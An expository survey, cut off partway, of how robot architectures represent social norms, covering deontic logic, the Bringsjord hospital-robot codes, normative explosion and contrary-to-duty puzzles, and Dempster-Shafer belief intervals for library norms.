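# How Robot Architectures Represent Social Norms

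## What a norm is and where a robot can store one

Social norms are rules of conduct that members of a community follow and expect one another to follow, such as waiting in line or keeping quiet in a library. Robots are entering hospitals, schools and private homes, where people will hold them to the same rules. Researchers in robotics, logic and psychology have proposed many ways of writing norms into a machine, which differ in the norms they can represent and how much computation they need.

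*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) opens with a phone ringing in a library. The phone's owner answers, whispers "hold on", walks out and takes the call in a normal voice. The paper identifies three norms in this scene: you should answer when someone calls you, you must not talk on the phone in a library, and you may briefly whisper in a library.

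A programmer could reproduce the scene with one fixed routine: if a call comes in while the robot is in a library, whisper two words, leave, and resume. The routine would not help at a funeral, and the robot could not tell a visitor why it had walked off. To produce the behavior from the three norms, a machine has to store the action each norm concerns, whether the norm demands, forbids or allows that action, and the circumstances in which it holds. The machine must also detect when it is in a library and when it has left, since leaving lifts the ban on talking. It also needs a way to act when "answer" and "don't talk" conflict.

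DARPA, the US military research agency, used the same example in *Teaching Robots "Manners"* (2017), which announced the results of a project on human norms. DARPA program manager Reza Ghanadan said that people seem to have an enormous number of norms, that a situation activates only the relevant subset, and that norms can conflict and change continuously. Selecting that subset is called norm activation.

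### The definition

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context, where enough members of a community follow the instruction (prevalence) and enough demand that each other follow it (normative demand). The two conditions usually occur together, but when customs change, people may continue to demand a behavior that fewer of them practice.

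The same paper separates having a norm from behaving in line with one. An agent represents a norm if it knows that both conditions hold, and it complies if it follows the instruction for that reason. A library robot that is quiet only because its loudspeaker is broken doesn't represent a norm. Working systems often fall short of this demanding standard. For example, *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) stores each norm as a formula and a weight for its importance, neither of which records whether anyone follows the norm.

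A fuller format appears in Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, who write a norm as a tuple:

N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is the type of norm, f its force (how strongly people demand the behavior), and P here stands for prevalence. For the ban on phone calls, S might be the library's users, C being inside the library, A talking on the phone, D a prohibition, f fairly high, and P the extent to which users actually stay off their phones. Force, which this literature also treats as norm strength, differs from the robot's confidence that the norm exists. A robot may be quite certain that a weak norm exists.

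Malle, Bello and Scheutz leave punishment out of their definition of a norm because a community might uphold a norm without ever needing to sanction anyone. *NormGym* (2026), by contrast, treats social responses to violations as what sustains a norm. It is a simulated test in which a newcomer enters a community with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, and every violation triggers a public sanction. The difference matters for a robot partly because a robot that waits for sanctions as evidence will learn little in a community where everyone follows the norms. Olson's *A Formal Theory of Norms* defines a norm as an evaluative judgment of a behavior, with the context optional. Such a judgment can grade past behavior, but a robot choosing its next action still has to turn it into an instruction.

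The demand condition separates norms from habits and preferences. As Malle, Bello and Scheutz point out, many people put milk in their coffee but don't require it of each other, whereas they do require each other to queue for the coffee. A robot that only counted behaviors could treat milk as compulsory. Values such as fairness and dignity differ from norms in that they cover a wide range of actions and contexts and don't specify which action to take. "Respect other readers" expresses a value, and "don't take calls in the reading room" is one norm that serves it.

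### Obligation, prohibition and permission

In deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, O stands for obligation, F for prohibition and P for permission. The library scene contains one of each: O(answer), F(talk on the phone) and P(whisper briefly). Psychologists often say "prescription" for obligation.

One operator would be enough, because each can define the others. If O is the basic operator and ¬ means "not", then F(A) = O(¬A), because forbidding an action is the same as making its omission obligatory. An action is permitted when there is no obligation to omit it, so P(A) = ¬O(¬A). Permission could also be the basic operator, since O(A) = ¬P(¬A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* lists two more statuses in the traditional scheme. An action is omissible when it is not obligatory, and optional when neither the action nor its omission is obligatory. In a library,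 for example, reading is optional but being quiet is obligatory.

It seems obvious that whatever is obligatory is also permitted, and *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a conceptual overlap between the two types of norm. Under the definitions above, the principle becomes O(A) → ¬O(¬A), meaning that an action and its omission are never both obligatory. A logic that includes this principle therefore rules out in advance any case where a robot has both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it.

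A permission can make an exception to a norm, as permission to whisper in a library does to a general expectation of silence. The definition above leaves this out because it treats permission as only the absence of a prohibition, which a robot could infer from gaps in its list of prohibitions. In *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025), a man named Andy must go to work each weekday, but a permission overrides that obligation if he requests a day off. He must also keep work information from employees of other companies, yet must share information about a joint project with one of those companies. No permission settles this second conflict, so the system needs another way to rank the two norms.

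Forbidding an action, F(A), is logically the same as requiring that it not be done, O(¬A), but a robot uses prohibitions and obligations differently. Malle, Bello and Scheutz propose that obligations generate goals, with a priority set by their normative demand, that permissions affirm goals the robot already has, and that prohibitions stop it from pursuing a goal when a step or consequence is forbidden. Malle and colleagues (2020) add that a single obligation is enough to make an agent act, while no number of prohibitions could specify what it should do.

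The formula also has to include context. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues use an implication, C₁, …, Cₙ ⇒ D(A), where the C's are conditions such as "X is in the library" and D is any of the three operators. If the arrow is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, the statement is true whenever the condition is false, so "if the robot is in the library, it must yell" would be true of a robot standing in a car park. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle instead attach the context to the operator, writing D_C A to mean that in context C, action A is obligatory, forbidden or permissible.

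### Where a norm can sit in a robot

A robot architecture is the fixed arrangement of components that runs the robot. Perception turns camera images and sound into a record of what is where and who is present, and memory keeps that record. A reasoning component chooses goals, a planner works out a sequence of actions to reach them, and a motion planner turns "go to the door" into a path across the floor. A language component converts speech into symbols the other components can use, and converts symbols back into speech. Designers have put norms at several points in this arrangement.

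The most direct place to store a norm is in a test on candidate actions. Before the robot carries out an instruction or a step of its own plan, the reasoning component compares the action with the norms in force and blocks it if a prohibition matches. DIARC, an architecture from Tufts University, checks instructions in roughly this way. The test is easy to understand and to explain to a user, but scale is a problem. Malle, Bello and Scheutz warn that comparing every possible course of action with the robot's whole network of norms could quickly lead to a computational explosion, so the robot must first narrow down the comparisons, normally by context.

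A norm can also go into the planner, as a constraint or as a penalty. A constraint removes every plan that breaks the norm, so the planner has nothing left to choose from when all the available plans break some norm. A penalty keeps those plans available but makes them less preferable. Kasenberg and Scheutz use penalties for a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot, which may suspend a norm but incurs a penalty in proportion to the norm's weight for as long as the suspension lasts. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) addresses how to reuse norms in planning. It groups them into "institutions", which bind abstract roles to obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and then maps each role onto the particular people, robots and objects present. The designer can write "the customer must pay the seller" once and use it in any shop.

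At a lower level of the architecture, the motion planner chooses paths by adding up costs over the floor. A designer can raise the cost of the space between two people in conversation, or of a gap in a queue, and the robot will usually go round. This suits norms about distance and passing, but not a norm about phone calls. The finished cost map contains only numbers, and nothing in it stands for "queue" or "rude".

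A less obvious place to store a norm is in the rules a robot uses to interpret speech. People seldom give orders outright, because politeness discourages it, so a robot that takes every sentence literally will misunderstand its colleagues, as Wen, Siddiqui and Williams argue in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*. Their rules have the form u ∧ C ⇒ i, meaning that utterance u in context C implies intention i, and each rule has a pair of numbers for how well the evidence supports it. For example, "Could you get the door?" from someone carrying boxes is a request to open it. This is an odd sort of norm by the definition given earlier, because the community demands politeness from the speaker, and the robot uses its knowledge of that demand to work out what the speaker wants.

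The newest option is to give the norm to a language model as plain text. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests models that control a simulated household robot. The model receives the household's rules and images from the robot's viewpoint, and surrounding software converts its choices into robot commands. Nobody has to translate the rules into logic, and the model determines when they apply. *NormAct* (2026), another test of simulated robots, varies how much of the norm the model receives: the specific rule, a broad category of norm, or no cue at all. With no cue, no component stores the norm as a separate item. If the model still follows the norm, it is somewhere in what the model learned in training, and a designer can't edit it as they could a rule in a file.

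### Requirements for a norm representation

Kasenberg and Scheutz list requirements that can be used to judge all of these designs. A norm representation should depend on context, because not all norms apply everywhere. It should be communicable, because a robot blamed for walking out of a conversation can justify itself only by citing the norm. It should be learnable, if possible from a single spoken instruction, because nobody can supply a robot with every relevant norm in advance. They conclude that norms must be explicit, in a form the robot can inspect and put into words. The format should also be rich enough to cover typical human norms, and reasoning with it should still work when norms conflict. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) had earlier described the human norm system in similar terms in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, adding that it is structured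 and that people update it continuously.

Because norms depend on context, a robot must perceive a lot to apply them. Malle, Bello and Scheutz include in a context the place, the time, the type of event, the people present and their roles, and the robot's own role. In 2019 they judged that machines could not recognize such relations (this person, in this role, doing this, in this space). That judgment is now dated, since Kim and colleagues test models on everyday household scenes that depend on these relations, although the models tend to do worse when they must reason about what a resident saw or heard earlier.

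Explicitness is the most contestable requirement. Scheutz co-wrote all three papers behind the list and also builds systems with explicit norms, so cost maps and trained networks predictably score badly on it. One could argue that people will judge a robot by its conduct and care little about its data structures. The best defense of the requirement is in Malle, Bello and Scheutz's discussion of learning. A system that learns only to match observed behavior cannot distinguish a norm from a habit or a convenient movement, and it cannot recognize that two norms conflict because it has no norms to compare. Rules given as text partly meet the requirement, since anyone can read them, but the text alone doesn't show that the model acted because of them.

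Explicit norms cause problems when they conflict. Kasenberg and Scheutz define a norm conflict as a case in which φ and ψ are both obligatory but are not possible together. Suppose a robot interprets "answer the phone" as "start talking now" but is also obliged not to talk. Standard deontic logic allows it to combine these obligations into a single obligation to talk and not talk. The same logic makes anything that follows from an obligation obligatory too, and everything follows from a contradiction, so the robot can derive an obligation to do anything. Logicians call this normative explosion. A robot therefore needs one mechanism to keep the inconsistency from spreading and another to decide which norm to obey. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that every formal way of blocking the explosion weakens or gives up some principle of deontic logic that had seemed self-evident.

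## Two hospital robots governed by deontic logic

Deontic logic can govern a robot directly if the robot has a theorem prover, a program that tries to prove a conclusion from given formulas. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, propose that a robot should act only when there is a proof that the action is permissible. People choose an ethical code and write it in English, and engineers translate it into a deontic logic. The engineers add general truths about time, events and agents to the code, along with facts about the workplace, such as the hospital's floor plan. If the prover cannot determine whether an action is permissible, the robot suspends its activity while human overseers work out the answer.

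The example is set in an intensive care unit in an imagined 2020. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but getting stronger. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain and needs a very costly drug. Each robot could take one bad action. R1 could end H1's life support without human authorization to give the organs to five people on waiting lists. R2 could hold back H2's drug to save the hospital money. These actions appear in the formulas as *term* and *delay*.

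### The codes as formulas

The logic comes from the philosopher John Horty and has two operators that mention an agent. Δ_α P means that agent α sees to it that P, and ⊖_α P means that α ought to see to it that P. With these, Bringsjord and colleagues write four rival codes:

- J → ⊖_R1 term
- J* → J, and J* → ⊖_R2 delay
- O → ⊖_R2 ¬delay
- O* → O, and O* → ⊖_R1 ¬term

J is a harsh utilitarian code under which R1 ought to let one patient die to save five, and J* extends the harshness to R2. Code O, which is unrelated to the obligation operator O, requires R2 to give the drug on time. O* adds that R1 must keep H1 alive.

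To activate norms, the overseers simply assert the letter that stands for a code, and the code's obligations follow. Nothing else in the formulas depends on context. The circumstances that make *term* so bad (the missing authorization and the plan for the organs) appear only in the English description of the action, and the prover uses only the symbol. If a doctor did authorize the withdrawal of life support, some other component would have to recognize that the action no longer counted as *term*. The codes also have no weights or exceptions.

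Bringsjord and colleagues then give each combination of actions a label, with plus for good, minus for bad and exclamation marks for degree:

| R1 | R2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| keeps life support on | gives the drug on time | +!! |
| keeps life support on | delays the drug | − |
| ends life support | gives the drug on time | −! |
| ends life support | delays the drug | −!! |

Each row is a formula. The first is (Δ_R1 ¬term ∧ Δ_R2 ¬delay) → (+!!). The outcomes are labeled with symbols because numbers might suggest a measure of utility. The prover is not given the order of the labels, so it could not derive that "−" is better than "−!!". The overseers use the ranking when they ask which code guarantees the outcome they like best.

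For O* the proof runs as follows:

1. O* holds, because the overseers have asserted it.
2. Code O holds, from 1 and O* → O.
3. ⊖_R2 ¬delay, from 2.
4. ⊖_R1 ¬term, from 1.
5. Δ_R2 ¬delay and Δ_R1 ¬term, on the assumption that the robots do what they ought.
6. (+!!), from 5 and the first row of the table.

The same query fails for the other codes. Under J, R1 ends the life support, which leaves only the two worst outcomes, and J* leads to the worst one. Code O ensures that H2 gets the drug but places no duty on R1, so nobody can prove that H1 survives.

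Line 5 is a "key assumption" that Bringsjord and colleagues make about what they call stringent obligations: ⊖_α(⊖_α P) → Δ_α P. That is, if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then it does see to it that P. This does not follow from the meaning of "ought", since agents can fail in their duties. The codes, however, contain only single obligations, and the paper leaves it to human overseers with an interactive prover to establish that these are stringent. Given the assumption, the proofs are easy, and any standard prover for first-order logic (ordinary logic with "all" and "some") can check them. The user turns the operators into functions, so that the last part of O* becomes O-star ==> T(o(r1, n(term))), where T marks a theorem, o stands for "ought" and n for "not".

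### Standard deontic logic

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, rebuilt the hospital example in a simpler system, standard deontic logic, which has no operator for agency. It adds the single operator O to the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the system has all the tautologies of that logic as axioms, along with two axioms about obligation:

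- Distribution: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q))
- No conflicts: O(p) → ¬O(¬p)

It also has two rules of inference. The first allows q to be inferred from p and p → q. The second, necessitation, makes O(p) a theorem whenever p is a theorem. Necessitation applies only to what logic alone can prove, so a robot can't use it to infer that whatever happens ought to happen.

The usual interpretation uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Relative to any given world, the ideal worlds are those in which everything obligatory in the given world is true. O(p) is true when p holds in all the ideal worlds. An action is permitted when it occurs in at least one ideal world, and forbidden when it occurs in none. There must always be at least one ideal world, which guarantees the no-conflicts axiom because p and ¬p cannot both hold in that world.

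In the version by Furbach and colleagues, the second half of O* becomes O* → O(¬act(ag1, term)), where ag1 is the first robot. They require the outcome formulas to hold in the ideal worlds as well as the actual one, because otherwise nothing would connect the robots' actions in the ideal worlds with an outcome. To test a code, they assert it together with the statement that some ideal world lacks the outcome (+!!), and look for a contradiction. They translate the formulas into a description logic, a logic for defining concepts and their relations, and then into the input format of the Hyper prover.

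Hyper found the contradiction only for the code O*. It took 0.048 seconds, or about 2.6 seconds including the last translation step. Another reasoner, Pellet, took about 2.5 seconds. The example is tiny, so these times show little about how fast either reasoner would be in a working hospital.

Furbach and colleagues conclude from the contradiction that the best outcome "will come to pass" under O*. The contradiction shows only that the best outcome holds in every ideal world, meaning it is obligatory. Their encoding has no counterpart to line 5, so it does not establish whether the robots actually do their duty.

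### How a conflict makes everything obligatory

Suppose that a hospital uses J in one ward and O* in another, and a robot that works in both loads the two codes. Writing t for the ending of life support, J gives O(t) and O* gives O(¬t). The result is normative explosion, and deleting the no-conflicts axiom doesn't prevent it. Let q be anything at all, such as "the robot floods the ward":

1. O(t), from code J.
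2. O(¬t), from code O*.
3. t → (¬t → q), a tautology.
4. O(t → (¬t → q)), from 3 by necessitation.
5. O(¬t → q), from 4 and 1 by distribution.
6. O(q), from 5 and 2 by distribution.

The robot can now prove that it ought to flood the ward and, by substituting ¬q for q, that it ought not to. On the possible-worlds reading, t and ¬t can both be obligatory only if there are no ideal worlds, because no world contains both. "q holds in every ideal world" is then true because there is no ideal world where q is false.

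### Duties after a failure

Conflicts between codes are avoidable if overseers install only one. But a single sensible code can produce the same trouble as soon as somebody breaks a rule, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963. Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes no provision for this, and illustrate it with a human surgeon who fails to operate. The puzzle arises just as easily for R2:

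1. R2 ought to give H2 the drug: O(g).
2. It ought to be that, if R2 gives the drug, it records the dose as given: O(g → r).
3. If R2 does not give the drug, it ought not to record the dose as given: ¬g → O(¬r).
4. R2 does not give the drug: ¬g.

Any hospital would want all three rules, and a jammed drawer would make the fourth statement true. By distribution, the second statement gives O(g) → O(r), and with the first statement this gives O(r). The third and fourth statements give O(¬r). R2 therefore ought to record the dose and ought not to record it, and by the derivation above it ought to do everything else as well. The third rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when the robot has violated another obligation.

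An obvious repair is to write both conditional rules in the same form. If the third becomes O(¬g → ¬r), the contradiction disappears, but the new formula already follows from O(g). O(g) also implies O(¬g → r), which would have R2 record a dose it never gave, so the robot has no guidance after a failure. If the second rule instead becomes g → O(r), it follows from the fact that R2 did not give the drug, because its condition is then false.

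Furbach and colleagues prefer this last pattern, with the obligation inside the conclusion. They ran Hyper on a version of Chisholm's puzzle about stealing and punishment, and it detected the inconsistency of the original mixed encoding in 0.03 seconds. Their preferred encoding is consistent, but its ideal worlds are peculiar. For R2, it makes both O(g) and O(¬r) true, so in every ideal world the robot gives the drug and leaves no record of it. In the ideal worlds of the stealing version, a man who has not stolen is punished.

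According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, the fault must lie in the formalization, the logic or our intuitions. Many logicians blame the formalization and introduce a separate operator for conditional obligation, O(q | p), which means that q is obligatory given p. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (2023), which puts this kind of reasoning into a form software can process, gives the standard definition, under which O(q | p) is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. This requires ranking worlds from best to worst. The best are those where R2 gives the drug and records it, next are those where it does neither, and those with false records rank lowest. With this ranking, all four statements can be true together.

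The drawback is that R2 can no longer infer "I ought not to record it" from "I have not given the drug", because the best worlds overall are still those where it gives the drug and records the dose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise that allows the inference once the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it. This suits the hospital rather well, because R2 should try to open the drawer while there is still time to give the drug, and turn to the record only when that time has passed. But R2 then has to keep track of which facts are settled, and the code doesn't contain that information.

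Alf Ross's 1941 puzzle concerns a different weakness, the principle that whatever follows from an obligation is also obligatory. "R2 delivers the drug or destroys it" follows from "R2 delivers the drug", so if R2 ought to deliver the drug, it ought to deliver it or destroy it. Destroying the drug satisfies this second obligation. Some logicians think the puzzle rests on a confusion. For a robot, the second obligation is harmless as long as the original stays in force, since destroying the drug still violates the original. It becomes dangerous if a planner receives it as a separate goal and destroys the drug because that is easier.

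### Repairs and what they cost

Horty's logic, which underlies the hospital codes, belongs to a family called STIT, short for "sees to it that". The Stanford Encyclopedia explains the case for it with a gambler who has $5 and may bet it for a chance to win another $5. The gambler wins in all the best worlds, and must have bet to win. If "ought to gamble" means "gambles in all the best worlds", then the gambler ought to bet, which seems wrong. Horty instead compares the available choices. Betting could turn out better or worse than keeping the money, so neither choice beats the other and no obligation arises.

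Operators for agency also distinguish duties that are easy to confuse in English. "R1 ought not to end the life support" limits R1's own conduct. "R1 ought to see to it that the life support does not end", the form O* uses, is normally stronger because it could require R1 to stop someone else.

*The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026) formalizes ten readings of the principle that an agent ought to do only what it can do, so a designer using such a logic has to decide which of them the robot should follow. No one had published a procedure that settles questions in these logics by searching for a proof and is certain to stop until *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024). Adding agency to the logic does not resolve conflicts between obligations, because Horty's obligation operator obeys the same basic axioms as the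 standard one and the six-line derivation still applies.

Logicians have tried three ways of blocking the derivation, each of which gives up a different principle:

- Non-aggregative logics do not let a robot combine two obligations into one, which stops line 6. R1 can have a duty to end life support and a duty not to, without having a duty to do both at once.
- Logics without inheritance reject the principle behind Ross's puzzle, that the consequences of an obligation are obligatory. This stops line 5.
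- Paraconsistent logics deny that everything follows from a contradiction, so line 3 is no longer a tautology. They need a different account of "not", and worlds in which a statement and its negation are both true.

All of these approaches discard good inferences along with the bad one. Suppose that R1, besides its conflict over life support, has two duties unrelated to H1. It ought to visit the pharmacy, and it ought to hand in a prescription if it goes there. None of the approaches still allows the conclusion that R1 ought to hand in the prescription, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia makes with a similar case about delivering a letter. Adaptive logics recover most such conclusions by suspending a principle only for the obligations that conflict. A robot using them must be ready to withdraw a conclusion when it learns of a new conflict.

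In *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*, Nair doubts that any deontic logic can solve the problem and looks instead to the reasons that explain why an agent has each obligation. That approach seems right for a robot, because none of these weakened logics by itself determines which of two conflicting duties matters more.

Another line of work enlarges the language. The hospital codes name each robot and each action separately, which is impractical for general rules. Even Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being needs "all" and "every". Bringsjord and colleagues write that part of it as

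∀x ∀y ∀p ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊖_x ¬p))

so that every robot ought to prevent every state of affairs that would injure any human. Bringsjord's group went on to develop the deontic cognitive event calculus, which combines quantifiers of this sort with time and states of mind. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* describes it as a typed logic, meaning that it keeps agents, times, actions and events apart as different kinds of thing. It can express when an event happens and what an agent knows, believes or intends at a given moment. An obligation takes the form

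O(a, t, φ, happens(action(a, α), t′))

which means that at time t agent a has an obligation, if φ holds, to perform action α at time t′. For R2, φ might be that H2 is in pain, α the giving of the drug and t′ eight o'clock.

Intention matters for the doctrine of double effect, an old ethical principle that can excuse a harm that is a side effect of doing good, but never a harm that serves as the means. R1's *term* uses harm as a means, because H1's death supplies the organs. With a strong painkiller that might shorten a patient's life, the harm could be a side effect. The codes J and O* would represent these two actions as unrelated symbols, while the calculus can state the difference between them. Researchers have also used versions of the calculus to automate the false-belief task, a psychological test in which the subject must predict the behavior of someone who is mistaken about where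 an object is. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) presents a more expressive version that adds a logic of conditionals.

In return, the robot needs far more input. It must form beliefs about what patients and staff know and intend, and someone has to supply rules linking those beliefs to what its sensors detect. Because the language includes quantifiers, a prover may also fail to answer some questions.

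### What a proof guarantees

Bringsjord and colleagues defend their method as a way of establishing trust. A robot that passes every test may still fail on the next case, whereas a valid proof from true premises cannot have a false conclusion. They also insist on proofs in the style that mathematicians use, with suppositions and intermediate results, because people can follow these and software can translate them into English. In *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, his slides for a talk that year, Bringsjord (2006) called logic "our only hope".

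The argument is good but limited. Nobody could test a hospital robot in every situation it might meet, and a proof covers all the situations that fit its premises. But it is hard to know whether the real hospital fits them. Line 5, for example, is a premise about how the robots behave, and reasoning about ethics can't make it true of a robot with a faulty gripper. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord raise a related worry about software, that ethical control will be "at best dangerously brittle" unless designers build it into the operating system, presumably because other programs could otherwise bypass it.

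Translation from English is another weak point. In the 2006 paper, the formula for J* obliges R2 to delay the drug, but the English explanation beside it names R1. The error is harmless there, but in a working hospital, a prover given the wrong robot's name would produce a valid proof about the wrong robot. Symbols also need grounding. The prover can establish that R2 ought not to *delay*, but whether a ten-minute wait for a nurse's signature counts as *delay* depends on perception and on how the term was defined.

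Finally, the premises have to be consistent, and reports from a busy ward may conflict. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, from the same research group, treats inconsistency as "a virtual guarantee" when many agents send in reports, and proposes software to weigh the competing reports before anyone acts on them. Without such a step, a classical prover given one report that H2 has had the drug and another that H2 has not can prove any statement, including that R1 may end H1's life support.

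## Context-indexed norm networks and the norms of a library

The overseers of the two hospital robots install a code that stays in force until they replace it. A robot that carries books from a reading room to a café needs a different method, because many of its norms change at the door and nobody is there to install the new ones. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil proposed in 2015 that people manage such changes because they store norms as a structured whole, and each context activates only the part that applies to it.

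### Norms as a network

Malle, Bello and Scheutz describe this structure as a network. Each node is an instruction to act or not to act, with a number for how strongly the community demands it. A line between two nodes represents the probability that the same context activates both. "Be quiet" and "return your books" would have a strong link, since libraries activate both, while "be quiet" and "put on sunscreen" would have a weak link or none. Important or widespread norms form the core of the network, and weaker ones lie around it. They predict many tight clusters, one for each kind of context, with a few norms linking each cluster to others. In a library, a robot could then use only the library cluster. According to Reza Ghanadan of DARPA, norms seem to form a hierarchy as well as these context-based clusters.

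There are two models of how a context could activate its norms. In the whole-context model, the robot gathers features of the scene until one context is clearly the most likely, then activates all the norms of that context. It estimates an overall likelihood and doesn't require every feature, since a library without readers is still a library. In the single-feature model, individual features activate norms directly, and the robot never identifies the context. A person giving a speech activates "don't interrupt", and somebody else's phone activates "don't touch it". Because bookshelves, reading desks and whispering people usually occur together, the norms they activate should form the right set for a library.

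A robot that recognizes whole contexts would activate an entire set of wrong norms if it mistook a bookshop for a library. A robot that reacts to single features would make smaller but probably more frequent mistakes, such as whispering in a furniture shop because it has shelves. Malle, Bello and Scheutz suggest that the two processes could work together. Conspicuous objects would activate a few norms, and the robot would infer a likely context from them and then look for further features to confirm it.

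The evidence for the network is thin. Malle, Bello and Scheutz drew one from the norms that people listed for a picture of a library, with larger circles for norms that more people mentioned. Two years later, Malle and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of how people organize norms, apart from a modest correlation between how widely a norm is shared and how early people list it. It is also unknown whether norms are linked to each other in memory or only share triggers. Ordinary word associations would be a poor guide, because objects that are close together in memory can have different norms. For example, people are supposed to eat at a table and sit on a chair.

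### Five norms and their belief intervals

The robot formats that came out of this work keep the index from contexts to norms and leave out the links between norms. Sarathy and colleagues take the implication from context conditions to an operator and put a pair of numbers in front of it:

N := [α, β] :: C₁, …, Cₙ ⇒ (¬)D(A₁, …, Aₘ)

The A's are actions or states, and the optional ¬ negates the operator D. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and form a belief interval. Five norms for a library illustrate the format. Written out in full, the first is [0.9, 1] :: in(library, X) ⇒ O state(X, quiet), and the other four have the same condition:

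| Norm | Operator | Action or state | Belief interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | O | being quiet | [0.9, 1] |
| N2 | P | reading | [0.8, 0.95] |
| N3 | F | yelling | [0.9, 1] |
| N4 | O | talking | [0, 0.3] |
| N5 | F | talking | [0.3, 0.6] |

X can be any agent, so the norms apply to visitors as well as to the robot. Once the robot perceives that it is in the library, the condition is true and all five norms become active. N4 is an obligation to talk, which no library imposes. It is in the list because the robot can store evidence against a norm as well as for it, and the low interval marks N4 as almost certainly false.

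The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence from several sources. The robot has a total weight of 1, called mass, to distribute over the possible answers to a question. It may leave some of the mass undecided. For N5 the question is whether the library forbids talking. Suppose that the evidence puts 0.3 on "yes" and 0.4 on "no", and leaves 0.3 undecided. The belief in the norm is the mass that supports it, which is 0.3. Its plausibility is all the mass that does not count against it, or 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. In general,

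Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

and the interval is [Bel(A), Pl(A)]. The five intervals can be converted back into masses in the same way:

| Norm | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1: must be quiet | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| N2: may read | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| N3: must not yell | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| N4: must talk | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| N5: must not talk | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A single probability leaves out the undecided mass. A robot that knows nothing about libraries has the interval [0, 1] for every norm. A robot that has heard from a thousand readers, half of whom think the library forbids talking, has an interval close to [0.5, 0.5] for that norm. A probability of 0.5 would describe both robots, although only the first has much to gain by asking a librarian.

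Sarathy and colleagues describe N4's interval as tight and N5's as wider, but both are 0.3 wide. The robot has the same amount of evidence about each norm, but the evidence is consistent for N4 and mixed for N5.

Mixed evidence is harmless here, whereas two contradictory reports would let a classical prover derive anything. If a sign forbids talking and several readers chat beside it, the robot shifts some mass and continues. The deontic operators also matter less than in the hospital codes. According to a footnote in the paper, a designer could replace them with ordinary predicates, such as forbidden(X, talking). The axioms of deontic logic would then no longer apply, so they could not cause normative explosion. But the robot could not infer from a ban on talking that talking isn't permitted unless someone added a rule for this.

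A belief interval measures the evidence for a norm, not its importance. If one visitor warns the robot that the books on a certain shelf fall apart when touched, the interval for the norm against touching them might be only [0.2, 1]. A robot that ranked its norms by belief would put this one near the bottom, yet ignoring it could permanently damage the books.

Later versions add a separate number for strength. Malle, Bello and Scheutz let the operator itself take any value from 0 for prohibited to 1 for prescribed, with 0.5 for optional, and put an interval around that value. Malle and colleagues (2020) use a scale from −1 to +1 and tie it to ordinary words. In their studies, people largely agreed on the order of terms such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden", so a robot could infer a norm's strength from how someone states it. However, using one scale for all three operators can hide disagreement.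 If half a community requires an action and the other half forbids it, the average is the value for "optional", even though nobody in that community considers the action optional, and only a wide interval would reveal the split.

Sarathy and colleagues call a set of norms with the same context conditions and the same operator a norm frame. N3 and N5 form one, since both are prohibitions that hold in a library. N1 and N4 form another, and N2 is alone in its frame. Frames let the robot reason about a small set of norms at a time. To reason about the ringing phone, it needs at least three frames: obligations that apply when somebody calls, prohibitions in a library, and permissions in a library.

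### What people know about a place

The format assumes that people's norms depend on context, which Sarathy and colleagues tested in two experiments. In the generation experiment, 100 online participants each saw four photographs from a set of eight everyday scenes, including a library, a cave, a restaurant and a jogging path. They had 60 seconds per photograph to type actions. Some typed what one is allowed to do there, others what one is not allowed to do, and others what one is supposed to do.

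The reported results are for permissions. For the library, 84% of participants mentioned reading and 68% studying, while for the jogging path, 87% mentioned walking and 87% running. The seven most frequent permissions for each scene formed a list of 56, and only five of those actions appeared under more than one scene.

In the detection experiment, 360 participants saw the same pictures and judged 14 actions for each. Seven were local actions, the ones people had most often typed for that scene, and seven were imported from the lists for other scenes. Participants accepted 97.2% of the local actions as permitted, compared with 66.1% of the imported ones. The figures were 99% and 43% for the library, and 99% and 75% for the jogging path.

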